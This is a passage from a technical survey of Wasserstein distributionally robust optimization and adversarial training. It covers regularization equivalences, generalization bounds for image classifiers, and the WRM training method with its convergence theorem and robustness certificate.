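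$$\big(R+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2 .$$

The adversary reaches this value by moving each example in proportion to its residual, by ε|rᵢ|/R.

With one feature, θ = 1, two examples with residuals 0 and 2, and ε = 0.5, the ordinary loss is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Under the fixed budget, the residuals grow to 0.5 and 2.5, and the loss is (0.25 + 6.25)/2 = 3.25. For the $W_2$ ball, R is √2, so the loss is (1.414 + 0.5)², or about 3.66. The distributional adversary uses its whole budget to move the second example by 0.71 and leaves the first unchanged, because with a squared loss, the same movement raises the loss more where the residual is already large.

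Expanding the two squares shows where the objectives differ:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{fixed budget:}&\quad R^2+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\cdot\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2\\ W_2\text{ budget:}&\quad R^2+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\cdot R+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2\end{aligned}$$

In the middle term, the fixed budget multiplies the norm by the mean absolute residual, and the $W_2$ budget multiplies it by the root mean square residual. These are equal when all residuals have the same size, and they differ more as the sizes become more uneven. For normally distributed residuals, the mean absolute value is about 80% of the root mean square, so the middle term is about 25% larger under the $W_2$ budget. In the two-point example, shrinking the $W_2$ radius to 0.39 lowers the loss to 3.25, the same as under the fixed budget of 0.5.

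The $W_1$ ball is useless here because the worst-case squared loss is infinite for every nonzero θ. An attacker can move a share m of the mass by a distance s while keeping the average distance moved, ms, constant. The loss grows like ms², which increases without limit as s increases and m shrinks.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is the corresponding model for two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Its loss depends on the margin m = yθᵀx, which is positive when the classifier is right and large when it is confidently right:

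$$L(m)=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big).$$

Moving x by ε can lower the margin by ε‖θ‖\*, so the fixed budget gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(m_i-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big).$$

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived this formula for ℓ∞ perturbations and showed how large the shift can be when there are many features. Their logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s, but an attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. Each pixel adds the absolute value of its weight to ‖θ‖\*, so small changes to many pixels can produce a large shift.

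For the $W_1$ ball the worst case is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(m_i)+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_* .$$

Lowering the margin by 1 raises the loss by at most 1, so moving the data by ε on average adds at most ε‖θ‖\* to the mean loss. The Wasserstein worst case is never smaller than the fixed-budget one, because lowering a margin by ε‖θ‖\* inside the loss raises the loss by at most ε‖θ‖\*.

Suppose two examples have margins 0 and 4, with ‖θ‖\* = 1 and ε = 0.5. The ordinary loss is 0.36. The fixed budget raises it to 0.50, and the $W_1$ budget raises it to 0.86. The confident example explains much of the gap, since lowering its margin from 4 to 3.5 hardly changes its loss, while the $W_1$ budget adds a penalty of ε‖θ‖\* = 0.5 whatever the margins are.

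To come close to the full ε‖θ‖\*, the $W_1$ adversary has to use the steepest part of the loss, which lies at very negative margins. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) construct such an attack, which moves a small share η of a single example a distance of Nε/η and leaves everything else in place. As η shrinks, the mean loss approaches the formula's value without reaching it.

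They also compare this adversary with one that has the same average budget but must move whole examples. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use, the two are equally strong if at least one example has a margin below 1, because the loss already has its full slope there. The logistic loss reaches its full slope only at infinity, so an attacker who moves whole examples is always weaker. In the example above, that attacker reaches 0.67. Allowing mass to split also makes the calculation easier. When the slope condition fails, the problem over distributions stays convex, whereas Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues know of no efficient general method for the whole-example problem.

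The penalty formula assumes that examples can move any distance. In a training set of 10,000 with ε = 0.1, the budget could move one example by 1,000, but an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot move that far. When features have a limited range, the norm penalty is only an upper bound on the worst case. For piecewise linear losses such as the hinge loss, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a larger convex program that keeps examples within the range.

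The two objectives can also produce quite different weights. Suppose some boundary separates the classes with every example farther than ε from it. Multiplying θ by a large constant doesn't move the boundary but increases all the margins, so training against the fixed budget can keep pushing the loss towards zero by increasing the weights indefinitely. Under the $W_1$ budget, the term ε‖θ‖\* grows with the weights and keeps them finite.

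Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this difference before anyone had connected it with Wasserstein distance. They compared adversarial training with an added ℓ1 penalty and called the penalty more "worst case", because it stays active when the margins are good. For logistic regression with ℓ∞ distance, that penalty is exactly the $W_1$ worst case. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training of a neural network worked well at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but brought no benefit. This is only indirect evidence about distributional training, because a penalty on one layer is not the $W_1$ worst case of a whole network.

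The two objectives are closest early in training, when most margins are poor. According to *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), the loss is nearly linear at that stage, so shifting the margin inside the loss acts like adding a penalty to the loss.

### Familiar penalties as worst cases

Statisticians have long used regularization, which adds a penalty on the size of θ to the training loss, to stop a model from fitting noise. The lasso adds a multiple of the ℓ1 norm to the mean squared error, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared Euclidean norm. The formulas above show that certain penalties of this kind come from taking the worst case over a Wasserstein ball. The radius of the ball is the penalty's coefficient, and the ground cost determines which norm appears.

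In *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015), Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn put a Wasserstein ball around the training data and obtained regularized logistic regression as a special case. In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016), Blanchet, Kang and Murthy used the infinite label cost to make the match exact, proved similar results for support vector machines and the square-root lasso, and used this equivalence with regularization to choose the penalty weight from the data. The square-root lasso minimizes R + ε‖θ‖₁, which is the square root of the $W_2$ objective under ℓ∞ distance and so has the same solution. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (2017), Gao, Chen and Kleywegt showed that the $W_1$ result does not require a convex loss. It is enough for the loss to have a limited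 slope and approach its steepest slope far from the data.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues present the Wasserstein ball as a more principled basis for regularization than the usual heuristics. This is somewhat convincing, because the ball gives a meaning to both the penalty's norm and its weight. But in linear regression, a fixed budget does much the same. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) fitted models to ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients. As they varied the radius, fixed-budget training with ℓ∞ distance gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso. With Euclidean distance, the coefficients resembled those of ridge regression, except that they all became zero when the radius was large enough.

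The square-root lasso and fixed-budget regression share a practical advantage over the lasso. The right penalty for the lasso depends on how noisy the data are, which the user usually does not know. In the two expanded objectives, the factor in front of ‖θ‖\* contains the typical size of a residual, so the penalty grows as noise makes the residuals larger.

No $W_1$ ball produces the squared Euclidean penalty, although for each radius some weight on that penalty gives the same solution as the unsquared norm. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object to the infinite label cost because using it means assuming that every recorded label is correct. With a finite cost, the attacker can also flip labels, and the worst case is a convex program that no longer reduces to a norm penalty.

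### The orders between two and infinity

In September 2026, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, extended the regression results to every order p from 2 to infinity. They proved that the worst-case squared loss over the $W_p$ ball is

$$\max_{t_i\ge 0}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\theta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N t_i^p\le\varepsilon^p .$$

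In this formula, each example has its own budget tᵢ, and the adversary divides a common total among the examples. Earlier work had shown that the Wasserstein worst case is at least this large, but not that the two are equal for every such p. Equality means that the adversary gains nothing by splitting an example's mass and sending the pieces different distances. This holds because, for p ≥ 2, each further unit of transport cost used on an example adds no more loss than the unit before.

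For the two-point example above, the formula gives the following movements and losses:

| Order p | Movement, residual 0 | Movement, residual 2 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 3.66 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 3.46 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 3.33 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.25 |

Stefansson and colleagues then assumed that y is a linear function of x plus noise, and studied the mean squared difference between the fitted and true predictions on the training inputs. If the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, this error falls at least as fast as 1/√N for every p in the range. It falls as 1/N under ℓ∞ distance if a further condition rules out features that nearly duplicate each other. In both cases the radius does not depend on the noise level, so the whole family shares this advantage of the square-root lasso and fixed-budget regression.

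Simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ agreed with both rates. Those for the fast rate used ten independent features, five of which had a true weight of 3, and those for the slow rate used two features whose correlation approached 1 as the sample grew. These results give no reason to prefer either adversary for fitting linear data. However, the rates are upper bounds, and Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether p makes a large difference on some other problem.

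The orders do differ at extreme radii. When there are more features than examples, many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly. At a small enough radius, every order selects the one with the smallest ‖θ‖\*. The largest radius at which this happens is the same for all p above 2 and usually higher for p = 2. The expanded objectives show why. Once the fit is imperfect, the $W_2$ objective penalizes the root mean square residual, which is at least as large as the mean absolute residual, so the perfect fit usually remains optimal up to a larger radius.

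At the other extreme, all weights become zero once the radius reaches

$$\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{N^{1/p}\,\|y\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where the rows of X are the inputs and y is the list of their targets. This threshold is never higher for p = 2 than for p = ∞, as one would expect from the stronger adversary. Simulations with 30 examples and 60 features showed both transitions at the predicted radii.

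The group also wrote two algorithms for the whole family. One rewrites the task as a search for a saddle point, minimizing over θ and maximizing over a set of auxiliary variables, and passes it to a general solver. The other, the η-trick solver, handles ℓ∞ distance only. It repeats three steps:

1. For the current θ, find the adversary's best division of the budget.
2. Turn that division into weights on the examples and on the features.
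3. Solve a ridge regression with those weights to get the next θ.

The two algorithms reached nearly identical solutions. The η-trick solver was generally faster, by several orders of magnitude for p = 2 and p = ∞ but only slightly for p = 3 and p = 6. Both algorithms took considerably longer at these intermediate orders, where the worst case has no closed form. The average budget itself therefore adds little computation in linear regression.

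### What survives in a nonlinear model

A linear prediction changes at the same rate θ at every input, but a network's gradient with respect to its input varies, so the exact formulas no longer hold for networks. Gao and colleagues proved that, for smooth losses and small ε, the worst case is approximately the mean loss plus ε times an average, over the data, of the dual norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. The average is the plain mean for p = ∞ and the root mean square for p = 2. In linear regression this dual norm is 2|r|‖θ‖\*, which gives exactly the middle terms of the two expanded objectives.

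The error in this approximation shrinks faster than ε, but its size depends on how quickly the gradient changes between nearby inputs. At a fixed radius such as 8/255, the error may not be small. In logistic regression, one step along the sign of the gradient finds the exact worst case under ℓ∞ distance, but a network requires the repeated steps of PGD.

For a $W_1$ ball of any radius ε, the worst case is at most the mean loss plus ε times the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. Logistic regression attains this bound because its loss approaches the same steepest slope along the attack direction from every example. A network's steepest slope may lie in a part of the input space far from any data, and the bound is then much too pessimistic at small radii. Training a linear model against either adversary is also a convex problem, so any local minimum a solver finds gives the best θ. For a network,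 neither problem is convex, so a local minimum may not give the best θ.

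## How large the radius must be for an image dataset

The radius of a Wasserstein ball around the training set can cover both an attacker's changes to new inputs and the gap between the training sample and the true distribution. A fixed budget such as 8/255 usually covers only the attacker's changes. The claim that Wasserstein training guarantees performance on unseen data depends on the radius also covering the gap between the sample and the true distribution.

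Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, distinguish the allowance for attacks from the allowance for sampling by how each depends on the number of training examples N. The allowance for attacks should stay fixed as N grows, because collecting more images does not weaken the attacker, while the allowance for sampling should shrink to zero. Whether the guarantee is useful for images depends on how fast the sampling allowance can shrink.

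### A ball that contains the true distribution

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. A Wasserstein ball around their empirical distribution contains the true distribution only if its radius is at least the Wasserstein distance between the two. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bounded this distance for every finite order p and dimension d. For bounded data with d more than 2p, their theorem, restated in *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025), gives an average distance of at most a constant times $N^{-1/d}$, where N is the number of samples.

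The exponent comes from the number of points needed to cover a space. It takes roughly $(1/r)^d$ points for every location in a d-dimensional cube to have one within distance r, so N points leave gaps of about $N^{-1/d}$.

| Dimension d | $N^{-1/d}$ for N = 50,000 | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1,024 times |
| 30 | 0.70 | about a billion times |
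| 3,072 | 0.996 | $2^{3072}$, or roughly $10^{925}$, times |

Weed and Bach (2017) show in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that the rate is exact for $W_1$ when the data fill all d dimensions, so a better proof would not improve it. Changing the order p would not help either, as *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (Divol, 2021) obtains the same rate for every p up to infinity when the density has upper and lower bounds.

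The factor 0.996 multiplies a constant that depends on how spread out the data are, so it is not itself a distance. The distance $W_1$ is at least the average distance from a new image to the nearest training image, because any plan that turns the true distribution into the training set must move each new image to some training image. If images were pure noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, two of them would typically be 22.6 apart in Euclidean distance. The nearest of 50,000 would be about 21.7 away, more than forty times the usual attack budget of 0.5.

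Real photographs are much less spread out than noise, but two different photographs are still rarely within a distance of 0.5, which corresponds to a typical change of only 2.3 grey levels per value. A ball that contains the true distribution therefore gives the attacker enough budget to turn a typical training image into a different photograph, which is a far larger change than current networks withstand. The worst-case loss over this ball would still be a valid upper bound on the true loss, but it would be close to the highest loss possible, and training against it would favour a classifier that ignores the image.

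Photographs also occupy only a small part of pixel space, so the effective dimension is below 3,072. Even if it were 30, a number chosen for illustration, halving the distance would still take a billion times as much data.

Bai and colleagues use Fournier and Guillin's result to bound a network's accuracy on unseen data. Their guarantee can fail with probability up to $2K\exp(-K\varepsilon^{d}M)$, where K is a constant and M is the size of the training or test set, whichever is smaller. For CIFAR-10, M is 10,000. At ε = 0.5, $\varepsilon^{d}M$ is about $10^{-921}$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee unless K is extremely large. Bai and colleagues leave testing these bounds in practice to future work.

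### Covering only what the loss can detect

The 2019 tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes this dependence on dimension as fundamental, but adds that the ball does not have to contain the true distribution for the guarantee to hold. The worst-case loss over the ball only has to be at least as large as the true loss.

The radius can be much smaller if the worst-case loss only has to be at least as large as the true mean loss, and the ball need not contain the true distribution. For one classifier chosen in advance, the mean loss on N examples usually differs from the true mean by about $1/\sqrt N$ times the spread of the losses, whatever the dimension. The worst-case mean loss over a small ball of radius ε exceeds the sample mean by roughly ε times the size of the loss's gradient, so a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ can cover the difference. For CIFAR-10,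 $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.0045, and halving it takes only four times as much data.

Training chooses the classifier after seeing the sample, so the inequality has to hold for every classifier that training might choose. The known results differ mainly in the assumptions they make to ensure this.

Blanchet and colleagues avoid the problem by looking only at the best parameters, θ\*. The mean gradient of the loss at θ\* is zero under the true distribution, but usually not on a sample. Their method, robust Wasserstein profile inference, finds how far the sample must move to make this mean gradient zero. It then sets the radius so that, with, say, 95% probability, the ball contains a distribution whose mean gradient at θ\* is zero. In linear regression, this means moving the data just enough to make the residuals uncorrelated with every feature, which requires much less movement than matching the whole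 distribution.

The resulting radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. However, *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) points out that the result describes the limit in which N grows while the dimension stays fixed. A modern image network has far more parameters than CIFAR-10 has images, and many different settings of those parameters give the same loss, so there is no single θ\* to cover.

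Gao's own results hold for finite N and for p between 1 and 2. With a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss apart from an error of order 1/N. The main assumption about the data is a transport-information inequality,

$$W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}\quad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

It means that any distribution far from P in transport distance is also easy to tell apart from P statistically. For p = 1, it holds for all bounded data, with τ equal to twice the squared diameter of the input space.

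Because images are bounded, Gao's bound can be computed for a single network chosen before the sample is collected. In Euclidean distance the squared diameter is 3,072, so τ is 6,144. If the class frequencies are known, then with 95% confidence the true mean loss exceeds the sample mean by at most $\sqrt{3\tau/N}\approx 0.61$ times the network's steepest slope. In ℓ∞ distance τ is 2, and the multiplier is 0.011, or 2.8/255. Both multipliers are similar in size to ordinary attack budgets.

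Extending this to a whole family of networks requires a much larger radius. Gao's simplest argument multiplies the radius by roughly the square root of the number of parameters. With ten million parameters and 50,000 images, the radius becomes about 14 times √τ, or over a thousand in Euclidean distance, while two images can be at most 55 apart. A finer argument removes the dependence on the number of parameters for linear models, but the only neural network among Gao's examples has two layers, smooth activation functions and first-layer weights constrained to be orthonormal.

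Deep image classifiers fail other conditions of Gao's guarantee for the Wasserstein ball. For p = 1, the guarantee assumes that inputs can move without limit, but pixel values are bounded. For p = 2, it requires a loss whose gradient changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU networks. Gao leaves p = ∞, the case of a fixed budget, to future work.

### A guarantee that includes deep networks

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, come much closer to the networks people use. They prove that, with high probability and for every network in the family at once, the worst-case loss is at least the true loss whenever N is large enough and

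$$\rho>\frac{C}{\sqrt N}.$$

There is no additional error term. The radius ρ is in units of transport cost. If the cost is squared distance, the $W_2$ radius is √ρ and shrinks only like $N^{-1/4}$, where N is the number of samples, so halving the $W_2$ radius takes 16 times as much data.

In *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) had already proved a guarantee of this kind that also covers changes in the distribution between training and testing. Their assumptions included differentiable losses and squared Euclidean cost. Le and Malick's proof also covers attacks on new data. For moderate radii, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius ρ around the sample is at least the worst-case loss over a ball of radius ρ − C/√N around the true distribution. Training with radius ρ + C/√N therefore protects against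 an attack budget of ρ, even if the training ball does not contain the true distribution.

Deep networks satisfy most of the assumptions. The inputs must lie in a closed, bounded set, as images do. The loss must be continuous and the weights bounded, which allows ReLU units and max-pooling. The transport cost must be finite, which rules out an infinite cost for changing a label, but Le and Malick allow a finite one.

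The remaining assumption is that the critical radius is greater than zero. Each network in the family has an average cost of moving all the data to points where its loss is highest, and the critical radius is the smallest of these costs. A network whose final layer is all zeros gives every image the same loss, so no image has to move and the cost is zero. The family must exclude such networks, just as Le and Malick keep the weights of their linear models away from zero. At or above the critical radius, at least one network in the family has a worst-case loss equal to its highest possible loss.

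The theorem establishes the rate for deep networks, but it still does not provide a usable radius for CIFAR-10. The constant C grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and it depends on a quantity that Le and Malick estimate only for linear models. Even for logistic regression, their estimate makes C grow exponentially with the diameter of the data.

### Fixed radii and the 2026 results

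Birrell and Shen keep the radius at the attack budget and account for sampling error separately. They compare the lowest worst-case loss achievable on a sample of $N$ images with the lowest achievable on the true distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, the probability that one exceeds the other by more than $2D_N+s$ is at most $\exp(-2Ns^2)$. With 50,000 images, $s = 0.0055$ gives 95% confidence. $D_N$ measures how varied the networks in the family are, and under suitable conditions it shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

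The bound does not depend on the radius. Some earlier bounds for fixed radii became worse as the radius shrank, and others did not approach zero as N grew. Birrell and Shen assume that the losses are bounded, that their slopes are all below a common limit, and that the family has finite covering numbers, which count the networks needed to approximate all the others. Sinha and colleagues' bound for WRM also uses covering numbers. Deep networks with bounded weights meet these conditions, but for ten million parameters the usual estimate of covering numbers makes $D_N$ greater than 100, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

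Ordinary training has the same problem with large networks, and Birrell and Shen find that robust training does not make the bounds much weaker. Their theorem also covers fixed-budget training as a special case, in which the transport cost is zero within the budget and infinite beyond it. This weakens the claim that only the Wasserstein approach has a guarantee for unseen data. Fixed-budget training does need a separate term for the sampling error, which Wasserstein training can include in the radius.

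Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study the penalty form and allow any classification rule, not just neural networks. They prove a central limit theorem for the lowest robust loss achievable on a sample. The random variation of this loss around its average is approximately normal and shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ in any dimension. That average may differ from the true value, so they prove a second theorem, centred on the true value, for data smoothed by adding noise. Both theorems require a dual problem to have a unique solution, which they prove under general conditions when there are two classes.

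The dimension matters again when they bound the learned classifier's excess robust loss on the true distribution. The bound is a constant times the $W_1$ distance between the sample and the true distribution, so it shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, or at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension of bounded data. Unlike the dimension-free results above, this bound does not restrict the family of classifiers.

Kim and Kwon exclude the hard limit of a fixed budget because it can make the best achievable error jump when the data change only slightly. For example, suppose three equally likely classes each consist of a single point, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker can move each point by up to 1 in ℓ1 distance. All three can reach (0, 0), where the classifier can only guess and is wrong two-thirds of the time. If the third point starts any farther from the origin, it can no longer meet the others,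 and the best achievable error drops to one-third. A cost that grows smoothly with distance avoids this jump, which is a statistical advantage of the average-budget formulation.

### Choosing ε in practice

Gao notes that practitioners often choose the radius by cross-validation. They train at several radii and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. This is a sensible way to account for sampling error, and Blanchet and colleagues' method can replace it for models such as the square-root lasso. But cross-validation gives no estimate of how strong an attack to expect. Because robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, cross-validation on clean images would tend to choose a radius close to zero.

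For image classifiers, researchers usually set the radius to match an attack budget. Bai and colleagues use RobustBench's budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for Euclidean distance, along with some smaller ones. None of these budgets includes an allowance for sampling error.

A separate test set can provide that allowance for a finished classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, 10,000 test images are enough to show with 95% confidence that true accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below measured accuracy, regardless of the dimension or the number of parameters. The same margin applies to a certified lower bound on accuracy under a fixed budget. It also applies under an average budget if γ is fixed in advance, because the penalty form then turns the worst case into an average over individual images. These results hold only if the test images were not used to train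 the classifier or choose ε.

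## Training with a transport penalty: the method of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi

WRM, the training method of Sinha and colleagues, uses the penalty form with γ fixed in advance, so each example is a separate problem and the objective is an ordinary average:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)\big],\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|^2\big\}.$$

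Sinha and colleagues call φ the robust surrogate. It is the loss at the attacker's best destination minus the penalty for moving there. It is never smaller than the ordinary loss, because the attacker can leave the data point where it is and incur no penalty.

### One training step

With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, a training step works as follows:

1. Draw an example (x, y) from the training set.
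2. Starting at x, take gradient steps that increase the loss minus the penalty: $x^{t+1}=x^t+\eta\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^t,y)-2\gamma(x^t-x)\big)$.
3. Update the weights with the gradient of the loss at the final point, keeping the original label.

The third stage is the same as in Mądry and colleagues' method. The second stage differs from PGD because it has no projection. Instead, the γ term pulls the point back towards its start, more strongly the further it has moved, and the point stops where the slope of the loss equals 2γ times the distance travelled. An image therefore moves far where the loss is steep and hardly at all where it is flat, whereas PGD usually moves every image to the edge of an allowed region of the same size.

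Sinha and colleagues take 15 ascent steps per example. They report that training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

### When the search has only one peak

Gradient ascent on a network's loss may stop at a poor local maximum. A large enough γ removes this problem if the loss is smooth. Smoothness here means that some constant L limits how fast the gradient changes:

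$$\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x_1,y)-\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x_2,y)\|\le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

The constant L bounds the curvature of the loss, so the loss curves upwards by at most L in any direction, while the penalty γ‖x′ − x‖² curves upwards by exactly 2γ in every direction. Subtracting the penalty from the loss leaves a function that curves downwards by at least 2γ − L. If γ > L/2, this function is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size reduces the distance to that peak by at least a fixed fraction at each step.

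Sinha and colleagues write the threshold as L because they scale the cost to have a curvature of at least 1. Squared distance has a curvature of 2, which makes the threshold L/2. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) uses this second version.

A one-dimensional example shows the whole calculation. Let the loss be z²/2, so that L = 1, and let an example start at z = 1 with γ = 2. The attacker maximizes

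$$\frac{z^2}{2}-2(z-1)^2 .$$

The derivative is z − 4(z − 1), which is zero at z = 4/3. With a step size of 0.2, gradient ascent goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.28 and 1.312, and each step removes 60% of the remaining distance. At 4/3 the loss is 8/9 and the transport cost is (1/3)² = 1/9, so the surrogate is 8/9 − 2/9 = 2/3. Adding back the penalty γ × 1/9 = 2/9 gives 8/9, the loss at the moved point.

A smaller γ lets the example move further. At γ = 0.6, it moves to z = 6. At γ = 0.5 or below, the penalty no longer grows faster than the loss, so the surrogate is infinite.

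The argument fails for ReLU units because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite L bounds how fast the slope changes. Suppose the loss is max(0, z), γ = 2 and the example is at z = −0.1. The slope there is zero, so gradient ascent never leaves the starting point, where the objective is 0. The objective is higher at z = 0.15, where the loss is 0.15 and the penalty is 0.125, giving 0.025. Raising γ does not fix this, because the objective still has two peaks when the example is below zero and close enough to it.

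Finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard in general when an attacker may change each input value within a fixed interval, as under an ℓ∞ budget. To show this, Sinha and colleagues rely on a construction by Katz and colleagues that encodes any 3-SAT problem in the weights of a ReLU network. 3-SAT is a standard hard problem that asks whether a logical formula can be true, and finding the worst perturbation would solve it. The theorem establishes that some ReLU networks are hard to attack optimally. It does not show that a typical trained network is one of them, or that every smooth network is easy to attack optimally under a fixed budget.

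Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative z into $e^z-1$. Its slope approaches 1 from both sides of zero. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) point out in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the ELU has no second derivative at zero, but its gradient still changes at a limited rate, which is enough for the argument.

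### Convergence of training

With a single peak, the weight update uses almost the right gradient, and Sinha and colleagues can prove that training converges. Let F be the WRM objective and suppose that each inner search ends within δ of the highest value. For squared Euclidean distance and a suitable step size, their theorem gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2}{2\gamma-L}\,\delta .$$

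Here T is the number of weight updates, σ measures the noise from drawing random examples, and Δ is the starting value of F minus its lowest value. The constant $L_{\theta x}$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes as the input moves, and $L_\phi$ bounds how fast the gradient of F changes with the weights.

The first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate as in ordinary training of a nonconvex model. The second comes from the imperfect inner search, and more training does not reduce it. Both terms grow as γ approaches L/2, because $L_\phi$ also contains a fraction with 2γ − L in the denominator.

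The theorem guarantees only that training reaches a point where the objective is nearly flat, which may not be the best set of weights. Ordinary neural network training has the same limitation. Mądry and colleagues have no comparable theorem for fixed-budget training of deep networks.

### The certificate

WRM also gives an upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause on new data. Suppose the loss never exceeds some constant in absolute value. Then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for every θ, every ρ ≥ 0 and every γ ≥ 0 at once,

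$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)^2\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\epsilon_N(t).$$

P is the true distribution, so the left side is the worst expected loss on unseen data when the attacker's mean squared movement is at most ρ. The proof first uses the duality formula to bound this worst case by γρ plus the mean surrogate under P. A standard argument about averages then replaces that mean with the mean over the N training examples, which adds the error term $\epsilon_N(t)$.

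The bound is tightest at one radius, the mean cost of the moves that the attacker makes at the given γ. To see this, add a second example at z = 3 to the one-dimensional case above. At γ = 2 the two examples move to 4/3 and 4, with costs of 1/9 and 1, so the mean cost is 5/9. The surrogates are 2/3 and 6. At ρ = 5/9 the bound, leaving aside the error term, is 10/9 + 10/3 = 4.44, which is exactly the mean loss after the moves. At other radii it lies above the true worst case for these two examples:

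| Radius ρ (squared distance) | Worst-case loss | Bound with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 0.56 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 1 | 5.24 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 8.97 | 11.33 |

As a function of the radius, the bound is a line of slope γ tangent to the concave curve of worst-case losses. A different γ gives a line that touches the curve at a different radius, so one can certify the same trained network at several radii.

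The theorem holds for every γ, but using it requires the exact surrogate. If gradient ascent stops at a local maximum below the global one, the computed value is too small, and the upper bound may lie below the true worst case. When γ > L/2, the computed value is too small by at most ‖g‖²/(2(2γ − L)), where g is the gradient at the point where the ascent stops. Adding this amount keeps the upper bound valid.

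The error term is harder to deal with. For smooth enough families of models it is proportional to $\sqrt{d/N}$, where d is the number of weights, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for practical use where security is critical. They offer a second inequality that avoids it by asking only about a given set of test examples:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|x'-x_i\|^2\le\rho}\ell(\theta;x',y_i)\;\le\sup_{Q:\,W_2(\hat P_{\text{test}},Q)^2\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

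The left side is the mean loss under a fixed Euclidean budget of √ρ, so one calculation certifies a network against attackers with either a fixed or an average budget. The bound is looser for the fixed budget, because the first inequality can leave a considerable gap. It also covers only the n examples used. Extending it to new data requires adding a term for sampling error, which is small if the network is already trained and γ was chosen in advance.

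Users of a classifier care about errors more than about cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which equals −log p when the network gives the correct label probability p. If the network picks a wrong label, that label has at least as much probability as the correct one, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, or 0.693. Every error therefore adds at least log 2 to the total loss, and

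$$\text{worst-case error rate}\;\le\;\frac{\text{worst-case mean cross-entropy}}{\log 2}.$$

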